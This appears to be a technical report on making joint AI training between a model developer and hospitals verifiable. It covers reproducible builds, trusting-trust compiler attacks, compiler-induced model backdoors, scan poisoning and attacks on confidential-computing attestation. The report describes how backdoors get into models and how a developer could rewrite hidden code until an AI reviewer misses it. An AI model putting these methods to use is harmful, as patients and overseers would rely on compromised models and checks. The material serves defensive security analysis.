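| Unpinned dependencies | One party downloads a newer version of a library | Specify exact versions and hashes |

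The widely used GCC compiler writes random identifiers into its output when link-time optimisation is on. The Reproducible Builds project recommends the option `-frandom-seed`, which derives the identifiers from a fixed value, such as the file name.

A hospital that compiles the Linux kernel cannot produce the distributor's signatures on the kernel's modules, because it doesn't have the distributor's key. The Linux kernel documentation therefore describes two builds. The first leaves out the signatures, which the distributor publishes as separate files, and the second attaches them. The hospital can repeat both builds without the key.

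Exact version numbers don't always fix every input to a build. For example, the build of grep, a common search program, downloads translations from the internet. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes one rebuilding server that reported grep as reproducible and another, run by somebody else, that did not.

Profile-guided optimisation is harder to deal with. The compiler builds a trial version of the program, runs it to find out which parts run most, and then optimises those parts. The binary therefore depends on measurements that can vary between runs, and compilers for machine learning take far more of them.

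### Compilers that time their own code

A GPU can multiply two matrices in many ways, for instance by cutting them into larger or smaller blocks. The fastest way depends on the chip and the size of the matrices. An autotuner generates many versions of a kernel (a small program that performs one operation on the GPU), times them on the local machine and keeps the fastest. *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025) argues for autotuning because it gives nearly the best possible speed on many kinds of hardware without hand-written code for each.

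It also makes the compiled program depend on the machine that compiled it, and a difference in one kernel is enough to change the hash of the whole binary. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on three Nvidia GPUs for nine typical matrix multiplication sizes. The search selected the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three sizes. When the team repeated the search on a single GPU, the selection changed for one size, because two versions were almost equally fast and timing error determined which one measured faster.

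The effect also occurs in real programs. In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) used the XLA compiler to repeatedly compile AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. On Nvidia's L4 GPU, only 35 of 1,500 predicted structures were identical after a second compilation. Rerunning a compiled program gave identical files, so the differences came from the compilation. On two generations of Google's AI chip, the TPU, all 1,500 structures matched after recompilation.

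Pazienza compared predictions, not binaries. The differing predictions on the L4 are strong evidence that the compiled programs differed. Matching predictions on the TPU are weaker evidence that the binaries matched, because two different binaries could give the same predictions. Graphcore's compiler should rely less on timing measurements because it can calculate its schedule in advance, but Vaswani and colleagues did not test whether separate compilations match.

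On a GPU server, many kernels don't exist yet when the parties compare their container images. The image contains the script and a compiler, and the compiler generates the kernels after the job starts. Nvidia's driver can also translate an intermediate form of the program into machine code when the program loads, so the machine code may depend on the driver's version.

The parties can compile everything in advance for the server's exact GPU and put the result in the image, where a complete measurement covers it. Leaving the compiler in the image and matching only its inputs is easier, but then the host could slow the machine at chosen moments to influence which kernel the compiler measures as fastest. The host could choose only among versions that the agreed compiler generates, which might change the rounding but shouldn't add an instruction that copies scans.

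### Settings that make compilation repeatable

Nvidia's CUDA compiler, nvcc, can produce different binaries from the same source because an internal name changes between runs. In *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a programmer on Nvidia's forum reports compiling an unchanged file twice with version 12.6. The internal name of one variable contained the number 37308 the first time and 37378 the second, probably the process IDs of the two compiler runs. The difference disappeared when the programmer removed the anonymous namespace, a construct that keeps a name private to one file. Nvidia's manual also lists a `--frandom-seed` option, like GCC's, which the parties could try on their own code. Neither remedy should slow the program down, since only names change.

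OpenXLA, the project that maintains the XLA compiler, warns that two compilations of the same program can give binaries that produce different results. To address this, the parties can time the kernels once, save the choices and compile from the saved files. OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)* describes a store with one file per fusion, a group of operations that XLA merges into one kernel. If a fusion is missing from the store, XLA times it on the local machine as usual, so a single missing file can cause a mismatch. The parties can prevent this by setting `--xla_fail_on_autotune_cache_miss`, which makes the compilation fail if a file is missing.

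They can also switch the timing off. When Pazienza did this on the L4, all predictions matched after recompilation and the runs took 1 per cent longer. XLA's deterministic flag, which also avoids operations whose results vary from run to run, made all predictions match too, but runs took 3 to 27 per cent longer, depending on the GPU and the size of the input. A model that benefits more from tuned kernels could slow down more. All parties have to use the same flag, because the flag changed which structure ranked first in 11.3 per cent of predictions on the L4.

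Since version 3.4.0, Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, has been able to store its tuning choices. For older versions, one of Nvidia's software libraries has a deterministic mode that picks the configuration with the lowest estimated memory use and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Using a stored choice doesn't reduce speed on the type of GPU that produced it, but the configuration that needs the least memory may not be the fastest.

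PyTorch has a deterministic mode, but it covers the results of a run and not the compiled code. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the mode replaces operations with deterministic versions, reports an error where no such version exists, and holds only for one release on one platform. Users can stop PyTorch from generating kernels by turning off its compiler. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* lists this among the settings for repeatable training on AMD's GPUs, along with switching off kernel tuning, and warns, without giving figures, that users lose the speed-ups from compilation and tuning.

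TensorRT, Nvidia's compiler for finished models, times candidate kernels as well, and can save the timings for later builds.

Cooper and colleagues avoid timing by choosing the configuration from the size of the matrices alone, so a hospital would not need the server's type of GPU to arrive at the same choice. Their kernels gave identical results on all three GPUs and were 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier method for making results agree, though that method is slow. The system covers only a model's linear layers.

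### Debian's two measures

The best evidence on ordinary software comes from Debian, a Linux distribution with about 42,000 source packages. On 9 May 2026 it began blocking new packages from its testing branch, where it prepares the next release, if nobody can reproduce them. The block also applies to updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible (Debian, *bits from the release team*, 2026).

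Debian uses a rebuild service to test whether separate compilations produce identical binaries. Every official package has a .buildinfo file that records the environment in which Debian built it. The service recreates that environment, builds the package again and compares the result with the one that users download. Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that in May 2026 over 98 per cent of packages matched on each type of processor. For packages that are the same on all processors, It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* reports 23,731 matches and 414 failures, a match rate of 98.29 per cent.

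The other measure is a stress test, which builds each package twice and changes the build environment between the two. Reproducible Builds' *Variations introduced when testing Debian packages* lists the changes. The second build has a different user and computer name, Estonian language settings, a date 398 days from the first build's, and one processor core more or fewer. The test no longer varies the folder name and currently doesn't vary the file order.

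In June 2026, Reproducible Builds counted 95.4 per cent of packages as reproducible in this test on ordinary PC processors. Another 3.3 per cent gave two different results, and 0.9 per cent did not build. Leaving out the packages that did not build raises the rate to 96.7 per cent, so build failures account for part of the gap between the two measures.

Gevers (2026), of the release team, argues that the rebuild test is the one that matters to users because it covers the binaries they install, while acknowledging that some people call it easy. The rebuild test is also closer to the hospitals' situation, because they can agree on one environment. The stress test is a better guide for an auditor who wants to repeat the build a year later on a different computer.

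Debian grants exceptions to maintainers who can explain why they cannot fix a package. In late November 2026, one of the Debian release team's lists still exempted the Linux kernel. Earlier in the year, the same list had temporary exceptions for versions of GCC, Python and ggml, a library for running language models. A machine learning server needs a kernel and usually Python, so the hospitals could run into the same problems. A note from October leaves profile-guided optimisation to a broader discussion. Levsen (2026), a Reproducible Builds developer, expects it to take a few more years for every package in a Debian release to match on all eight processor types.

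### Python packages and container images

Rebuilds match the original much less often where nobody enforces reproducibility. *No Snake Oil* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular Python packages with two tools. About two thirds built successfully, but only 15.4 per cent of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1 per cent of the other's were identical to the published file. The sample contained only pure-Python packages. Machine-learning packages often also include compiled GPU code, which gives them more ways to differ.

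Container images are no easier to reproduce. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled 2,000 software projects with a Dockerfile, a recipe for building an image. Of the 1,123 images that could be built, only 30 (2.7 per cent) were identical across two builds. Another 209 matched after a correction for timestamps, but the remaining 78.7 per cent still differed. Both builds ran on the same platform, so two hospitals with different machines could expect even fewer matches.

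Most of the remaining differences came from carelessly written recipes. Many images contained installation logs or leftover download caches, and compiled files differed in 20 per cent of the images that Solarin analysed. For example, one image for running language models, based on Nvidia's CUDA image, keeps the package lists, manual pages and Python's download cache. Its developers could remove all three by adding a few words to the recipe.

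Separate builds match much more often when the build environment is specified exactly. Reproducible Builds (2026) cites a study by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann of Nix, a package system that does this, which found that up to 93 per cent of Nix packages were reproducible in 2024. The report also describes DevGuard, a security project that builds its container images with Nix on two independent platforms, one of them hosted by the German government, and compares the hashes.

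No one appears to have measured how often machine-learning packages or GPU container images in general come out identical when built separately. The parties would have to test whether their own image does, well before they rent a server.

### The chance that 200 packages all match

Suppose the image contains 200 packages, and each one matches with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all of them match is:

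`0.98^200 ≈ 0.018`

The hospitals would succeed only about 1.8 per cent of the time, and on average four packages would differ.

In reality the packages are not independent, because many share a compiler or a packaging tool, and a fault in that tool affects all of them. If the 200 packages formed ten groups of 20 that always matched or failed together, the probability that all 200 match would be `0.98^10`, or 82 per cent. Whether a package matches also depends on specific faults rather than on chance. A package that puts the date in its binary will differ every time, and one without such faults should match every time. Debian publishes the results for each package, so the parties can look up their 200 in advance and repair or replace the bad ones.

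The parties also don't have to compile everything. If they download 195 packages as finished binaries and check them against the agreed hashes, those packages will match. If each of the five left to compile has a 98 per cent chance of matching, the probability that all five match is `0.98^5`, or about 90 per cent.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

If the hashes of two images differ, the parties can narrow the search down step by step:

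1. They compare the layers. A container image is a stack of layers, and its manifest lists a hash for each. Solarin rebuilt the official image for the programming language Go and found that the second and fourth of its five layers differed from the published ones.
2. They open the first layer that differs, because later layers may have used its files. They compare the hashes of the files inside and examine the first mismatch with diffoscope, a program that decodes many file formats and displays the differences in readable form. In the Go image, the two versions of the second layer differed in size by nine bytes, and the cause was timestamps.
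3. One party builds the image twice on the same machine. If the two results differ, the likely causes are the time, random numbers, parallel work or the timing of kernels. If they match, the parties should look for a difference between their machines. The tool reprotest, described in a manual page from Arch Linux, can vary chosen factors, such as the folder name, the clock or the number of cores.
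4. They remove the cause or pin it. If they pin it, the new setting becomes part of the workload configuration.
5. Everyone rebuilds with empty caches and compares again. If a later layer still differs, they repeat the procedure from there.

For a Graphcore job, they would compare the manifest and each chip's binary in place of layers.

The cause of a mismatch may be easy to overlook. Cooper and colleagues found apparent differences between GPUs in up to 37.6 per cent of one model's answers because the model's standard template inserted the current date into every request and some of the tests had run on the following day.

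Some differences are too laborious to remove. *No Snake Oil* presents a tool that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. In two sets of rebuilds, it accepted 60.2 and 78.9 per cent as equivalent to the published file. The parties still have to choose one binary, because the hardware compares exact hashes. A hospital that has accounted for every difference between its own binary and the developer's could adopt the developer's hash as its reference value. If any difference remains unexplained, the hospital should not release its key, because even nine bytes can hold either a date or a changed instruction.

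### What the parties lose by sharing files

Parties can avoid mismatches most quickly by all using the same prebuilt toolchain (the compiler and the tools around it). A match then shows only that the binary came from the agreed script and that toolchain, not that the toolchain itself is free of tampering.

For open-source tools, the parties can recover part of the check with the help of outsiders. Reproducible Builds describes repro-threshold, a program that lets Debian install a package only if a chosen number of independent rebuilders (two in the demonstration) have confirmed it. Outsiders can't rebuild nvcc and Nvidia's other closed-source software, so the parties have to trust Nvidia for these, as they already do for the GPU.

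Sharing a stored tuning file is less risky because the file contains choices between kernels, and each hospital still compiles the kernels itself. A dishonest developer could, however, use the file to select slow kernels or influence the rounding. A hospital with the same type of GPU can repeat the timing, but finding a different fastest kernel is not evidence of cheating, since the ranking of kernels with almost equal speeds changes between runs.

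A cache of compiled kernels is more dangerous than a tuning file, though the two can look much alike. The cache contains machine code, and a compiler that finds a kernel there uses it without recompiling the source. A hospital that accepted such a cache from the developer could approve code it had neither read nor compiled, so it should delete any compiled cache before it builds.

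## Whether an identical binary is a safe one

Suppose the developer and both hospitals have emptied their caches, compiled the agreed script separately and got the same hash. They now know that they all have the same program, but it could still have a flaw. The compiler they share could have added the flaw, or every reviewer could have missed it in the script or the starting weights.

### A compiler that adds its own code

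Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a C compiler that he had altered in two ways. He made it recognise the source code of the Unix login program and add a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made it recognise its own source and put both alterations into the new copy. He compiled the altered source once and then restored the original. From then on, compiling the clean source produced an altered compiler, and the login program kept its extra password "with no trace in source anywhere".

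If all three parties compile the training script with such a compiler, they get the same altered binary, so their hashes match. They cannot find the alteration by reading the script or the compiler's source.

Thompson tried the attack on colleagues. According to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The users noticed this and experimented until the mechanism broke, perhaps without ever realising what it was.

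Thompson's version also stops working if the compiler's source changes so much that the altered copy no longer recognises it. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, removed this weakness by altering strip, a tool that deletes unneeded information from finished binaries and doesn't read source code. They replaced one copy of strip among the prebuilt tools from which the Linux distribution NixOS builds everything else. That copy altered the next strip, which was built from clean source, and so on down the chain. The team then built a complete graphical installer without failures, and almost every program in it contained their code, which in this demonstration only printed a message.

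An attacker would have to get the altered file into the distribution's starting set of tools. But if they did, two hospitals that built their container image from this set could get identical, infected images.

A small developer probably can't tamper with the official copy of a widely used compiler, but it could offer the hospitals a doctored copy to save them the trouble of installing one. Something similar happened in 2015 with XcodeGhost, a counterfeit version of Apple's programming tools. By one security firm's estimate, app makers who used it put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps without knowing it. The hospitals should get their compiler directly from its maker and check the maker's signature.

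### Testing one compiler with another

A signature on a compiler doesn't help if the maker's own copy is infected. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a test for this case from an idea by Henry Spencer. The test requires a second compiler, which doesn't need to be fast or produce efficient code.

Take a compiler that its makers compile with itself. Let A be the binary they distribute, s its source code and T the second compiler. Writing `T(s)` for the binary that T produces from s, the test has two steps:

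`B = T(s)`

`C = B(s)`

The tester then compares C with A. B normally differs from A because T generates different machine code. But if A is clean, B and A are translations of the same source, so they must produce the same output from the same input, and C is identical to A, bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's alterations and T does not, B and C are both clean, so C differs from A.

To escape detection, an attacker would have to infect both compilers in a way that affects the test, without knowing which second compiler the tester will pick. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (de Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira, 2025) notes that this makes an undetected backdoor less likely but not impossible. A hospital can make the attack harder still by repeating the test with a third compiler.

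Wheeler proved the method's logic formally and tried it on four compilers. One was a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, which failed the test as it should. Another was GCC, which he tested with Intel's C compiler. The GCC results matched bit for bit only after Wheeler corrected a problem in GCC's build process, which had reused a library from the first step instead of recompiling it.

Programmers have since applied the method to GNU Mes, a small C compiler intended as a clean starting point for building a whole operating system. They compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler considers this only moderately strong evidence, because the three systems share many components.

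The test can also cover tools such as strip. Wheeler recommends defining the "compiler" to include every program that could interfere, and rebuilding them all from a separate, trusted system.

### Applying the test to machine-learning compilers

Wheeler's experiments covered only compilers for C and Lisp. Machine-learning compilers are harder to test in some respects, but the hospitals would not need a second machine-learning compiler.

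XLA, for example, is written mostly in C++. Suppose its makers compiled it with Clang. A tester would compile Clang's source with GCC, use the resulting Clang to compile XLA's source, and compare the result with the XLA binary that the makers distribute. Wheeler's method requires Clang, but not XLA, to be deterministic here, so it doesn't matter that XLA may choose different GPU kernels from one run to the next.

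The tester also needs the source code and an exact record of the original build. Wheeler had trouble recreating the GCC binary in the Fedora distribution because nobody had recorded enough detail about how it was built. Debian's .buildinfo files now record that detail for Debian's own packages, but a tester would need the same information for XLA.

Closed-source software is the biggest obstacle. On Nvidia's GPUs, even an open-source compiler normally relies on some of Nvidia's closed tools and libraries, which the hospitals cannot rebuild. Wheeler suggests that an organisation with access to the source could run the test and publish hashes of the source and binary. The hospitals would then have to trust that organisation, and they still couldn't read the source.

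AI may make second compilers easier to write. In early 2026, Anthropic had a group of AI agents write a new C compiler, which eventually passed 99 per cent of its test suite. But Regehr (2026) reports that it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from one random program generator and 5 of 101 from another. In Wheeler's test, such an accidental error would most likely cause a false alarm rather than hide a backdoor. The compiler is not much use for testing XLA, though, because it compiles only C, and it would have to compile Clang or GCC, which are written in C++.

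Other ways of verifying a compiler are further from practical use here. De Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira calculate one number from the source and another from the binary, and the two match only if the binary contains all the statements of the source, in the same order, and nothing else. Their compiler handles only a subset of C that excludes pointer arithmetic. Machine-learning compilers merge and reorder operations to save time, so their output would fail this test.

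If Wheeler's test succeeds, the compiler's binary contains nothing that is missing from its source, but the source itself may be malicious. In *ImpNet*, for example, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified the TVM machine-learning compiler so that it added a hidden rule to every model it compiled. Whenever a picture contained a certain faint pattern, a compiled image classifier gave the answer the attacker had chosen, and it classified all other pictures normally. The rule was not in the training data, the weights or the model's architecture, so nobody could have found it by examining them.

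Wheeler's test would expose such a compiler if the attacker had altered only its binary. If the attacker had added the code to TVM's public source, for instance as part of support for a new chip, the test would miss it and somebody would have to find it in the source.

### An honest compiler that changes a model's answers

Even a compiler free of malicious code can create a backdoor. Machine-learning compilers reorder calculations, which changes the rounding. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs of ordinary models before and after compilation. The outputs differed by less than a millionth, and none of the 100 test pictures per model got a different answer.

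The team then built models that exploit these tiny differences. They tested six image classifiers with three unmodified compilers (PyTorch's, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. Before compilation, adding the attacker's trigger to a picture had no visible effect, and four backdoor detectors rated the models about as harmless as clean ones. After compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer in 96.6 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and compiler. On ordinary pictures, the compiled and original models agreed at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

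Comparing binaries would not reveal a backdoor that relies on the compiler's rounding differences, because the compiler introduces the same differences for every party. Agreeing on a compiler version even helps the attacker, who then knows which differences to expect. In one experiment, the trigger worked 99.8 per cent of the time with PyTorch's compiler on the GPU but no better than chance with the five other combinations of compiler and hardware, so a hospital that tested the model on its own CPU would have missed the backdoor.

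In the hospitals' project, the developer is in the best position to do this, because it supplies secret starting weights and later distributes the finished model to clinics. Training on the hospitals' scans would probably weaken a backdoor in the starting weights. Chen and colleagues tried further training as a defence on three models:

| Model | Trigger success in a clean model | With the backdoor | After further training |
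|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 10 categories | 9.95% | 100% | 24.43% |
| VGG-16, 10 categories | 9.95% | 100% | 18.39% |
| ResNet-18, 100 categories | 1.10% | 99.99% | 4.78% |

The trigger still worked much more often than chance. Further training also does not protect the clinics if the developer adds the backdoor after the joint training ends.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found "natural triggers" in 31 of them. These are patterns that nobody planted but that make the compiled model give a different answer from the original at least 80 per cent of the time. They are less alarming than the planted backdoors because the team searched for pictures on which a model was almost undecided between two answers, so that a rounding error could change the result, and because the resulting patterns were large.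 Still, compilation can change a widely used model's answers without any attacker. Further training did not remove the natural triggers either.

Formal verification would be a more thorough defence, but Chen and colleagues write that existing tools cover only some of a compiler's steps and look for logical errors, whereas rounding differences are a normal part of the calculation. For now, a clinic could run every scan through both the compiled and the uncompiled model and ask a radiologist to examine any scan that the two classify differently. If the experiments are a guide, fewer than one ordinary scan in a thousand would need review. This check would at least double the computation required, and it would not catch a backdoor that works in both versions.

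### Patient data in the finished model

Even without a backdoor, the agreed program can leak scans through the model it trains. Training stores information from the data in the weights, and Hynes and colleagues point out that an algorithm could copy its input into them. The receivers can then search the model for traces of individual patients for as long as they like.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, A the training program and R any set of possible models. The program is differentially private if, for every such choice:

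`Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ`

The smaller ε is, the less the model reveals about whether a particular record was in the data. δ allows for rare exceptions. Hynes and colleagues chose ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001. Since e^4 is about 55, an outcome can be up to 55 times as likely with a patient's record as without it, which is a fairly loose limit.

The program works out separately how each image would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise before averaging the changes over a batch of images. In tests on small photographs, accuracy fell from 89.5 to 84.4 per cent for one network and from 92.4 to 90.8 per cent for another. The first network made about 50 per cent more errors, which would be a serious loss for a program that looks for bleeding in the brain. Training inside an SGX TEE with this protection took 5 to 9 per cent longer than ordinary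 training.

The hospitals would also have to decide what counts as one record. If a patient has ten scans and the program protects each scan separately, the limit for the patient is closer to ε = 40, which offers no meaningful protection. Protecting all of a patient's scans together requires more noise or more patients. Either way, the model may still reveal facts about a hospital as a whole, such as how common bleeding is among its patients.

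The noise must also stay secret, which conflicts with the usual way of making training repeatable, where the parties agree on a random seed beforehand. The developer would then know the seed and could calculate the noise, so the guarantee would no longer hold against the developer. Instead, the program could generate the seed inside the chip from a secret random number from each party, much as Graphcore's security controller generates the checkpoint keys.

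Differential privacy also makes review easier. If the program processes each record separately, limits its effect, and adds noise before updating the weights, a hidden line of code that copies pixels into the updates can leak only a limited amount. Reviewers can then concentrate on checking that no code bypasses these steps, for instance by writing scans to a log file.

The parties can also restrict who receives the model. In the design by Vaswani and colleagues, the chip encrypts the finished model for the agreed receivers only. The hospitals could require the only receiver to be another TEE, which answers questions about new scans but never releases the weights. The agreed program could also limit the number of questions and give only short answers, so each reveals little. The developer could no longer inspect or improve the model, and the hospitals would depend on the TEE's security for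 as long as the service ran.

### Poisoned scans

The hospitals' own data can also be dangerous. Vaswani and colleagues trust each party with the integrity of the data streams it supplies, and Hynes and colleagues assume that everyone provides data honestly. Encryption and attestation cannot detect a scan with a false diagnosis, since the hospital that supplied it encrypted it correctly.

A dishonest hospital, or one employee with access to its files, could add a small mark to some scans that show bleeding and label them healthy. The model might then learn to overlook bleeding wherever the mark appears. In Clifford and colleagues' comparison of earlier attacks, one of this type succeeded 93 per cent of the time on average and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2.4 per cent. Another attack left every record genuine and changed only the order of the training data, and it succeeded 45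 per cent of the time on average.

The agreed program can defend against the second attack by shuffling all the data with the jointly generated secret seed. It can defend against false labels by checking each stream before training for signs such as duplicate scans, unusual proportions of diagnoses or identical marks. It can also train one model with a hospital's data and one without, then test both on the other hospital's scans. This roughly doubles the work and shows only whether the data reduce general accuracy, so a backdoor that reacts to a rare mark could go undetected.

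Someone may also have to inspect suspicious scans. The other parties are not allowed to see them, so the hospital that supplied them would be checking its own data unless everyone agrees on an outside radiologist.

Differential privacy limits poisoning as well as leakage, because no single record can change the model much. The limit weakens with each record a party adds, so it offers less protection against a hospital that supplies thousands.

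### How well reviewers find planted flaws

Most of these defences are part of the agreed script, so they depend on reviewers noticing if one is missing or doesn't work. The known cases suggest that people often discover hidden code by accident. Users of Thompson's compiler noticed that a file was growing. Wheeler also describes how the programmer Mike Stute spent 15 days trying to modify a program before he realised that the compiler kept putting the unwanted code back. In both cases, the hidden code came from a compiler's binary.

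These cases don't show how often reviewers succeed, because nobody can count the flaws that were never found. They also involve tampered tools, whereas the hospitals' reviewers would be looking for a few bad lines in a script they can read in full. That should be easier, but the developer can make the lines look like an ordinary mistake.

Automatic tools can miss a backdoor in a compiler. Clifford and colleagues explain that standard code analysis would not flag their modified compiler, because it looks for faults such as memory errors and the added code had none. Only a line-by-line reading of the source would find the addition, and they write that people rarely do this now that the tools have become so complex. In code reconstructed from the finished binary, the addition took up about 600 of a function's roughly 12,000 lines. Random testing exposed the accidental errors in the AI-written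 C compiler within about a hundred programs, but it doesn't help against the backdoor in *ImpNet*, because the pattern that activates it is one of 2^300 possibilities.

Reviewers also have to read every version of the source. Wheeler describes an attack in which malicious code appears in one release of a compiler's source and is removed from the next. By then, the compiler binary is infected and passes the infection on. A reviewer who compares only the first and last versions of the source would miss the attack.

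An AI reviewer could cheaply read every line of every version, which would help a hospital with only one programmer. But the developer can run the same AI on the script first and rewrite the hidden lines until it flags nothing, so the hospitals should not tell the developer which models and instructions they use.

The hospitals can also test their reviewers. Before the real review, someone the hospitals trust could plant ten different leaks in copies of a similar training script and give the copies to the human and AI reviewers. If the reviewers find only six, the hospitals need better reviewers or a simpler script. Even finding all ten would be only moderately reassuring, because the developer may be better at hiding leaks than the person who planted them.

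## Whether an attestation report can be believed

Good reviewers and matching binaries protect the hospitals only if the chip runs the binary in its attestation report and keeps the scans hidden. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's TEE, users have to trust that AMD put no backdoor in its chips, kept its root keys secure, wrote firmware without exploitable flaws and distributed authentic certificates, and that the cryptography is sound. The guide adds that somebody with physical access to the running machine and specialised equipment can break the guarantees.

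For TEEs in general, a hospital that accepts a report makes five assumptions:

1. The maker certifies only genuine chips, and its firmware works as intended.
2. The key that signs the reports stays inside the chip.
3. The operator learns nothing useful from the traffic between the processor and its memory, and cannot usefully alter it.
4. Side channels, such as timing and power consumption, reveal little.
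5. Nobody can break the signatures, hashes and encryption.

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect that attackers will most often take over a program inside a sound TEE, for instance through a bug. The report then still contains the program's correct hash, so an auditor can trace the fault. Corrupt hardware is worse because it can issue reports with any contents, which makes comparing them with a reference value useless.

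### The maker's certificates and firmware

Graphcore's security controller creates its own secret, so the manufacturer cannot copy the key of an existing board. The manufacturer could still certify a key that it holds outside any board. As Gloria Z points out, anyone able to certify a key can produce valid reports without a chip. Two hospitals can probably accept this risk, since a chip maker would gain little from their scans and could lose its business. Rival states may prefer a design that doesn't require them to trust the same chip.

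Attackers could also tamper with the hardware at the factory. Vaswani and colleagues assume that attackers control manufacturing and assembly once the chip's design is final. To detect a swapped controller, the manufacturer puts a secret into the first firmware layer of each batch. After assembly, the manufacturer sends the board a random number, and only a controller with the genuine firmware can return the right signature.

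Honest mistakes in firmware are a more likely problem than fraud, and outsiders have trouble finding them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. After AMD published part of its security firmware in 2023, a researcher found typing errors and missing input checks in it, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026). In February, AMD (2026) disclosed more flaws that its own and outside auditors had found. One could let an attacker switch on a debugging interface in the chip and read confidential data.

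Updates repair most of these flaws, but a hospital benefits only if it rejects reports from machines that lack the updates. AMD has fixed a fault that could let an administrator load malicious microcode, the processor's lowest-level software, and a virtual machine can confirm the fix through its attestation report. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from late 2025 for another flaw, and a separate bit in the attestation report shows whether a machine has them. For one processor family, the update left the boot loader's version number unchanged, so a hospital that checked only that number could accept a machine without the update.

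A correct report also doesn't protect the parties' data if the host can interfere with the program later. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes a software attack that changes the stack pointer inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The stack pointer is a register that marks a program's place in its working memory. According to Shen and Qin, changing it could corrupt data or make the program run different instructions. AMD has issued updates against the attack.

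### A root secret that updates cannot replace

AMD's processors derive the key that signs reports from a secret in the hardware and from the firmware's version number. The purpose is to make a stolen key useless after an update. In simplified form, the processor computes a chain of hashes:

`s_255 = root secret`

`s_(v−1) = H(s_v)`

Firmware version v receives only `s_v`. An attacker who breaks into version 20 can hash `s_20` to get `s_19`, but cannot compute `s_21`, because that would require reversing the hash function. Once the hospitals require version 21, the stolen `s_20` no longer helps the attacker.

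Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from an AMD Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They needed control of the server's software and firmware, which every operator has, but not physical access. An attacker with the root secret can compute the whole chain and sign reports for any firmware version, including the newest.

The attack starts by exploiting an old firmware flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls this exploit a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on current firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the theft of the root secret, AMD replied that it saw no need to act because the theft depends on that flaw.

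This reply is unconvincing if the operator is hostile. The operator chooses which firmware the server starts with, and the code that loads it is fixed in the chip and accepts old versions. The operator can therefore go back to the vulnerable firmware, and the secret remains valid after the next update. The hospitals' best defence is to reject all reports from Milan processors. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

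Graphcore's controller derives its keys from hashes of the firmware instead of version numbers. Shen and Qin discuss this as a possible remedy for AMD, because altered firmware would then produce the wrong key. The change would stop one of their two methods of extracting the secret, but AMD could no longer release several firmware builds under one version number.

### Cheap devices on the memory bus

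A server processor keeps most of a TEE's data in separate memory modules and encrypts the data on the way there. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that SGX on personal computers had stronger memory protection but covered at most 512 megabytes. To cover up to a terabyte, the makers gave up some of that protection. Server processors now encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. An observer can't decrypt a value directly but can recognise it when it reappears at that address, and can sometimes work out what it is.

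Researchers have published several attacks that use a device in or beside the memory modules. The table lists them alongside the theft of AMD's root secret.

| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Products affected | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | One-time access to a memory module, with equipment for about $10 | False SEV-SNP attestation | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD added a check |
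| Battering RAM (2025) | A device on the memory connection, for under €50 | Reading and writing of protected SGX memory, and a break of AMD's protection | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | A device that only listens to memory traffic | An SGX attestation key | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | A listening device for under $1,000, and control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD virtual machine | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory; indirectly, Nvidia's GPUs | Out of scope |
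| BadFuse (2026) | Control of the server's software and firmware | The root secret behind the attestation keys | AMD Milan processors | No action needed |

BadRAM uses a memory module that reports a false size to the processor, so that two addresses lead to the same memory location. In their *BadRAM* slides, De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) list a check for such duplicates among the countermeasures now in use. Battering RAM gets around this check because its device behaves normally while the server starts and creates the duplicates later. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, describes the flaw as fundamental to modern cloud hardware.

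Earlier researchers had put the cost of observing memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their device from second-hand parts and consider it within reach of a hobbyist. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) relays a news report that the attack takes three minutes and also requires a compromised operating system kernel. A dishonest operator can meet that condition because they already control the host's kernel.

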